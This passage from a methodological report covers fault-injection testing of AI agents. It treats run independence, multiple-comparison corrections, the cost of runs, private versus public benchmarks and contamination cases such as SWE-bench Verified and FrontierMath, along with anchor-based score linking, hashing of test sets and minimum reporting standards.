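With a deterministic engine, a fixed seed and the same starting state, every run of a task follows the same trajectory. The agent passes either every run or none, so the estimate of pass^k is always 1 or 0 and the agent looks perfectly consistent. To measure variation, the tester should use a different seed for each run and record it. If the faults are random, their seed should also change between runs, or the result will apply to only one sequence of faults.

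Runs can also be linked by accident. Mehta points out that a database changed by earlier runs would break the independence that the statistics assume. A slow model server can do the same. Suppose the server is overloaded on half of all nights, and the agent always fails on those nights and always succeeds on the others. Its average success rate is 50%, so four independent runs would all succeed about 6% of the time, but four runs on the same night would all succeed 50% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared hidden condition can only raise pass^k above the value for independent runs, and suggests treating a large gap as a warning.

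A tester who runs every repeat on one night would see a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Spreading the runs over several sessions avoids this. Fault and control runs should also alternate, so that a slow server affects both.

### Several comparisons at once

A test with six types of fault and three measures makes 18 comparisons. If none of the faults has an effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one comparison has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%. The tester could then easily report a fault that has no effect as the agent's weak point.

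The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The timeout in the earlier example had a p-value of 0.04. If it was one of six faults tested, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008, and the result is no longer significant. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Iannillo and colleagues used for their nine quality scores, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

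Correction makes it harder to find any difference, so it offers little reassurance when the tester hopes to find none, as in the check that a fault-injection proxy is harmless when it passes everything through. An equivalence test is better. The tester decides in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, perhaps two points, and then checks that the whole confidence interval is within that limit. The tester should also choose the main comparison before the first run and treat the others as leads for further tests.

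### How long the runs take

Han and colleagues report that AgBench's 1,920 runs took about 440 device-hours, or 13.75 minutes per run. The table uses that average to estimate the machine time needed for 80% power, with one run per task in each condition. The estimates assume that results differ between conditions on 20% of tasks, or 30% for the 20-point drop.

| What the tester wants to detect | Tasks | Runs | Machine time |
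|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-point drop from one fault | 51 | 102 | 23 hours |
| A 10-point drop from one fault | 149 | 298 | 68 hours |
| A 5-point drop from one fault | 620 | 1,240 | 12 days |
| A 10-point drop from any of six faults, with Bonferroni correction | 230 | 1,610 | 15 days |

The six faults share one set of fault-free runs, so the total is 7 × 230 = 1,610 runs. Measuring pass^4 with eight runs of each of 100 tasks would take another 800 runs, or nearly eight days.

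The average of 13.75 minutes includes cloud models and up to eight tasks running at once. The local-only agent took 16.7 minutes per task when running one task at a time on the RTX 5090, so the 298 runs would take 83 hours. Shorter tasks save far more time than a faster graphics card would. If the calendar assistant needs one minute to move a meeting, the same 298 runs take about five hours, and a tester can repeat them overnight after every change to the agent.

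## Private tests and comparison across studies

A tester can measure an agent's success rate to within a few percentage points and still not know how it compares with other testers' results, because nobody else has run the same tasks. Publishing the tasks would make comparison possible, but it also creates other problems.

### The case for private tasks

The airline can't publish its confidential bookings, and its access rules can be sensitive too. Under role-based access, which Mohammadi and colleagues also discuss, a supervisor may be allowed to see a passenger's full history while a temporary worker isn't. A test of those rules has to reproduce them, so publishing the test would help an attacker.

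Private tasks also match the tester's own work. An airline deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how it handles the airline's own fare rules, slow search function and customers. A hundred tasks that test this are more useful for that decision than the agent's rank on a public benchmark built around an invented airline's policies.

A model that has seen test questions or answers during training may score higher than it would on new tasks, a problem called contamination. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports record scores only on its semi-private and private task sets (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends keeping questions or answers private. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

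Keeping a test file private doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen the tasks, though. A task based on an old public bug report may be in the training data even if the test file was never shared. If the tester runs a hosted model on the tasks, the model's provider receives them. Developers can also fit an agent to private tasks by rerunning the same hundred after every change and keeping the changes that raise the score.

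To avoid this, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest only for the final score. With 100 tasks, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, enough to detect only a large drop. The Network also notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. A tester with a small set would do better to write new tasks for the final test.

### The case for public tasks

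Anyone can read a public task's instructions, look for bugs in its verifier and rerun the agent. With a private set, readers have to trust the tester, who may also be selling the agent.

Public tasks also let testers compare a new model's score with every earlier score on the same tasks, provided that the conditions match. For a local tester, they are the easiest way to detect a badly configured model server. A private score of 40% could mean that the tasks are hard, the model is weak or the chat template is broken. If the same setup also falls far below the model's published score on public tasks, the setup is the first thing to check.

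Three well-known benchmarks ran into trouble in 2026, each for a different reason.

### SWE-bench Verified: models had seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 repair tasks from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. To select them, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

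They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for features that the description left out.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, are flawed. A programmer who failed these but solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. That left only about three points in which to measure improvement, unless models passed tests that they should fail without inside knowledge.

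Some models evidently had such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which software release had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after receiving only the task's ID.

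The audit proves exposure but doesn't measure how much that exposure raised any model's score. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model recalled. GPT-5 also had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have leaked hints, although a second model checked for this. Because the tasks are public, readers can check the flawed tests themselves.

All three models in the probe were hosted, but developers of open-weight models also train on public code. A local tester can run a rough version of the probe by giving the model a task's ID or the first half of its description and asking for the rest. A model that recites the rest has seen the task, but a model that fails to recite it may have seen it too.

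### FrontierMath: errors in a mostly private set

FrontierMath consists of original, very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. Only 12 of its 338 problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the original set.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, though human reviewers had not finished checking them. Earlier estimates were much lower. Epoch AI's second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known, uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

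Few outsiders could have found these errors, since they couldn't read the problems. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because difficult tasks are hard to check even when they are public. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark.

The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a backlist page that reposts Epoch's announcements. That makes sense if every model lost points on the same flawed problems. Flawed tasks distort the results more in a fault test, because a verifier that rejects every answer fails the agent with and without the fault, which hides part of the drop in score. If 42% of the tasks in a private set had such a verifier, a real drop of 10 points would show up as 5.8.

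The publisher of a private test set should also state who can see it. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch also runs its own evaluations, which provide some check on developers' figures. According to a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's run of o3-mini scored 11%, while OpenAI's announcement included a figure of at least 25%. The commenter could only guess at possible causes, such as extra computing power or different tools.

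### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in simple games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score on the semi-private set as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's "harness" is mostly what this report calls the agent stack, because it determines how much of the earlier conversation the model gets back. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows three of the six reasoning settings.

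| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the table shows that the harness accounts for the gap. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 without it.

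OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

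Both scores are valid for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its provider's own features. It is a mistake to compare one model's adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% from the adapter spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, a comparison TNW had printed itself. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was still very large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

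A local tester can do the same by running a plain, published agent stack for comparisons and the company's real stack to decide whether to deploy. Keeping the tasks private would not have prevented this confusion.

### A public subset and fixed versions

The simplest way to recover some comparability is to run public tasks alongside the private ones, with the same model, stack and machine. AgBench, which also reuses public tasks, is a good example of how to report such runs. Han and colleagues give the exact llama.cpp commit and the coding agent's version (Pi v0.84.1), so another tester with the same hardware can repeat the runs.

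The International Network recommends checking that results are broadly consistent with published scores. It suggests doing this before the full run, on the items set aside for exploration. It also warns that badly configured models are a particular risk when evaluators run the models themselves.

A model may score lower on private tasks than on public ones because of contamination or because the private tasks are harder. Comparing several models helps separate these explanations. If one model scores 5 points lower on the private tasks and another scores 25 points lower, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the second gap. The second model may have seen the public tasks, or it may be worse at the company's kind of work.

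Public benchmarks change too, so two scores on the same named benchmark may not be comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its agent stack in February 2026. A model that solves 80% of the 484 could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6% on all 500, depending on the 16 missing tasks. The stack upgrade could affect scores more, so scores from before and after it need separate columns, as do scores on the two versions of FrontierMath.

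The International Network recommends numbering versions of the tester's own tasks, as in 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Even a bug fix in a verifier can change a score, so the tester should regrade the saved results of earlier runs with the corrected verifier.

### Linking scores through an anchor

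Two studies with different private tasks can share an anchor, a model tested in both. Suppose the anchor scores 60% in study A and model X scores 70%. In study B, the anchor scores 40% and model Y scores 55%. X has a higher score than Y, but study B's tasks were probably harder, because the anchor scored lower there.

The comparison works better in log-odds than in percentage points. If p is the success rate, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rise from 85% to 95% is about three times as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 60%, because it removes two-thirds of the remaining failures.

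| Study | Model | Score | Log-odds | Lead over the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anchor | 60% | 0.41 | – |
| A | X | 70% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| B | Anchor | 40% | −0.41 | – |
| B | Y | 55% | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Y leads the anchor by more than X does, so Y may be stronger despite its lower score. Adding Y's lead to the anchor's log-odds in study A gives about 1.01, which converts to a predicted score of 73% for Y on study A's tasks, compared with X's 70%.

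The prediction is very uncertain because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 tasks in each study and one run per task, the difference between the two leads is 0.16, with a 95% margin of about ±0.8 if the runs are independent. Each study would need about 2,400 tasks for a difference of this size to be statistically significant.

### When the link fails

Linking assumes that a change of tasks or conditions shifts every model by the same amount in log-odds. The original and shared-stack scores in the UniACE study by Zhu and colleagues can be used to test this. The leads below are calculated from those scores, and each should be the same in both columns if the assumption holds.

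| Tasks | Models compared | Lead with original stack | Lead with shared stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | GPT-4o over GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o over GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.84 | −1.14 |
| τ²-bench airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 over GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| τ²-bench retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 over GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| τ²-bench telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 over GPT-4.1-mini | 3.28 | 0.93 |

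The lead stayed the same in one row out of five, and that could be luck. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo as an anchor between the two retail tests would have been badly misleading. The tasks were the same in both columns, so the agent stack alone can make a link invalid. Studies that share an anchor should therefore also share a plain stack, at least for the linking runs.

The anchor must also run the same way in every study, including its quantization and server settings. In the comparison by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 24% on one engine and 82% on another. That is a difference of 2.7 in log-odds, about 16 times the difference between X's and Y's leads. Open-weight models make better anchors than hosted ones because each tester can keep the exact file.

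Other failures come from the tasks. If study B consists mostly of coding and Y's developer trained it for coding, Y's lead won't carry over to rebooking flights. If the anchor has seen study A's public tasks, its score there is too high and X looks weaker than it is. Scores near 0% or 100% are also unsuitable, because a single task changes the log-odds too much. With 50 tasks, going from 48 passes to 49 adds 0.71 to the log-odds, more than Y's whole lead.

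A less obvious problem is that the measured lead depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model leads the anchor by 1.0 in log-odds on every task. If the anchor has a 50% chance on each task, it scores 50% and the model scores 73%. If the anchor instead has a 95% chance on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest, it still scores 50%, but the model scores only 55%, and the lead calculated from their overall scores shrinks to 0.2. Two studies could therefore report very different leads for equally good models.

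Results for each task allow a better analysis. The US standards agency NIST applies generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3. These statistical models estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation. They still need some overlap between studies, such as several shared language models or tasks.

Using two or three anchors from different model families also helps the tester check whether the studies differ only in difficulty. The first anchor's log-odds fell by 0.81 from study A to study B. If a second anchor's fell by only 0.2, the studies differ in some other way too, and the tester shouldn't link them.

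### Shared faults and outside review

A fault profile contains no customer data, so a tester can publish it even if the tasks must stay secret. The published file should include the faults, their timing and persistence, the seeds, the rule that turns a seed into a particular fault, and the version of the injection proxy.

The same profile can still be mild in one study and severe in another, because the damage depends heavily on whether the model can do the tasks without tools, as in the MCP-Injector experiment. Both studies should therefore run the anchor with and without faults. If its score falls from 80% to 40% in one study and only to 70% in the other, the faults did much more damage in the first.

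Outsiders can't repeat the private part of a study, but a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can inspect it on the tester's machine. The reviewer should choose which tasks to inspect, so that the tester can't pick the best ones. For each task, the reviewer can work out the correct outcome without looking at the expected one, run the verifier on right and wrong solutions, and read some failed trajectories. The reviewer can then rerun the anchor to check the reported scores.

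A small sample can expose a very bad set. If 42% of the tasks are faulty, ten random ones will include at least one faulty task 99.6% of the time. If 5% are faulty, ten tasks will include one only 40% of the time, and the reviewer needs 59 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. Epoch's early second reviews found about 1 in 20, so even expert reviewers can miss a lot.

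An official service that holds test data would be another option. NIST has launched a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, but it will initially focus on large vision-language models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### What a hash proves

A tester can also show that a private test set hasn't changed, without revealing it. Before the first run, the tester puts the tasks, verifiers, fault profile and analysis plan into one archive and computes its hash with a standard function such as SHA-256. Changing a single character would produce a completely different hash. The tester then posts the hash somewhere that reliably records the date.

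A reviewer who later receives the archive computes its hash again. If it matches the posted hash, the archive hasn't changed since the hash was posted, so the tester can't have removed its hardest tasks or loosened one of its verifiers after seeing the results.

A matching hash doesn't show that the tasks are good. If Epoch had published a hash of FrontierMath's first version, the file would have matched it even though 42% of the problems needed attention. A match also doesn't prove that the reported runs used the archive, or that the agent's developers hadn't practiced on the tasks beforehand. A tester could post hashes of ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the best result, so the reviewer should ask for every hash the tester posted.

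The tester has to keep the original archive, because rebuilding it can change the stored file dates and therefore the hash. If the contents are short enough to guess, an outsider could hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the archive prevents this. Hashing each task separately, with its own random string, lets the tester reveal one disputed task and keep the others secret.

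Woo and colleagues used hashes to lock their registered analysis scripts before the data existed, and later archived the plans, hash lists, raw outputs and analyses. This makes it much harder to pick an analysis for its pleasing result. However, their own reports of bugs and deviations are more informative about the quality of the work than the hashes.

### Reporting standards

Several bodies published guidance on reporting in 2026, though none of it is specific to local fault tests. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for language models and agent systems. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analyzing and reporting the results.

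The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers who also wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* say they want the draft to cover repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults as well.

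Reading full transcripts of τ-bench runs showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which final scores would not have shown. A company with confidential bookings can't publish such transcripts, but it can publish a pass or fail for every numbered task and let a reviewer read the transcripts.

The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of both the tested model and any judge model, recording the model version, code commit and all settings, and tagging runs to distinguish debugging from final ones. Its guidance does not cover agent evaluations or building one's own tests, and a local tester with private agent tasks is doing both. However, the network notes that many of its practices still apply to agents.

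Results also need a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that evaluators save results in incompatible forms across papers, leaderboards and logs, and that different evaluation frameworks produce different scores for nominally identical tests. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched a shared format and database, also called Every Eval Ever. The format also supports local evaluation runs, according to the coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*. One record in the datastore gives a Grok 2 score on GAIA and lists Inspect 0.3.87 as the software and a third party as the evaluator.

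Contributors can also send a record to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record, as EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. A shared format makes missing settings easier to spot, but it doesn't make different tests equivalent.

### A minimum report for a local fault test

The table gives a minimum report for the airline agent, with invented results. A report on real customer tasks can include every row without quoting the tasks.

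| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Main question | Does a timeout on the first flight search lower the share of completed rebookings? Chosen before the first run. |
| Private tasks | 100 tasks, version 1.2.0, with invented bookings. Hash posted before the first run. |
| Exposure | The developers tuned the agent on other tasks. No hosted model received these. |
| Outside review | One reviewer checked 59 randomly chosen tasks and found no errors. |
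| Public tasks | 30 named τ-bench airline tasks, with scores from the same setup. |
| Agent | Weights file, quantization, engine build, chat template, and the commit of the agent stack. All server settings attached. |
| Anchor | A named open-weight model in a published stack, with its scores on both task sets, with and without the fault. |
| Fault | The first search never reaches the server and times out. Later searches work. Profile, seeds and proxy version attached. |
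| Exposure to the fault | The fault fired in 97 of 100 runs. The other three agents never searched, and their runs stay in the main result. |
| Grading | A program checks bookings and payments. It passed a correct solution and rejected a near miss for every task. |
| Main result | 80 of 100 passes without the fault and 70 with it. 15 tasks changed from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass. The drop is 10 ± 8.5 points. |
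| Other outcomes | False confirmations, duplicate payments, correct stops and tool calls, counted separately for each condition. |
| Technical failures | Context errors, parsing failures and task timeouts, counted separately for each condition. |
| Records | Pass or fail for every numbered task is public. A reviewer can read the trajectories under a confidentiality agreement. |
| Limits | The result applies to one brief timeout in rebooking tasks, and not to long outages, false fares or attacks. |
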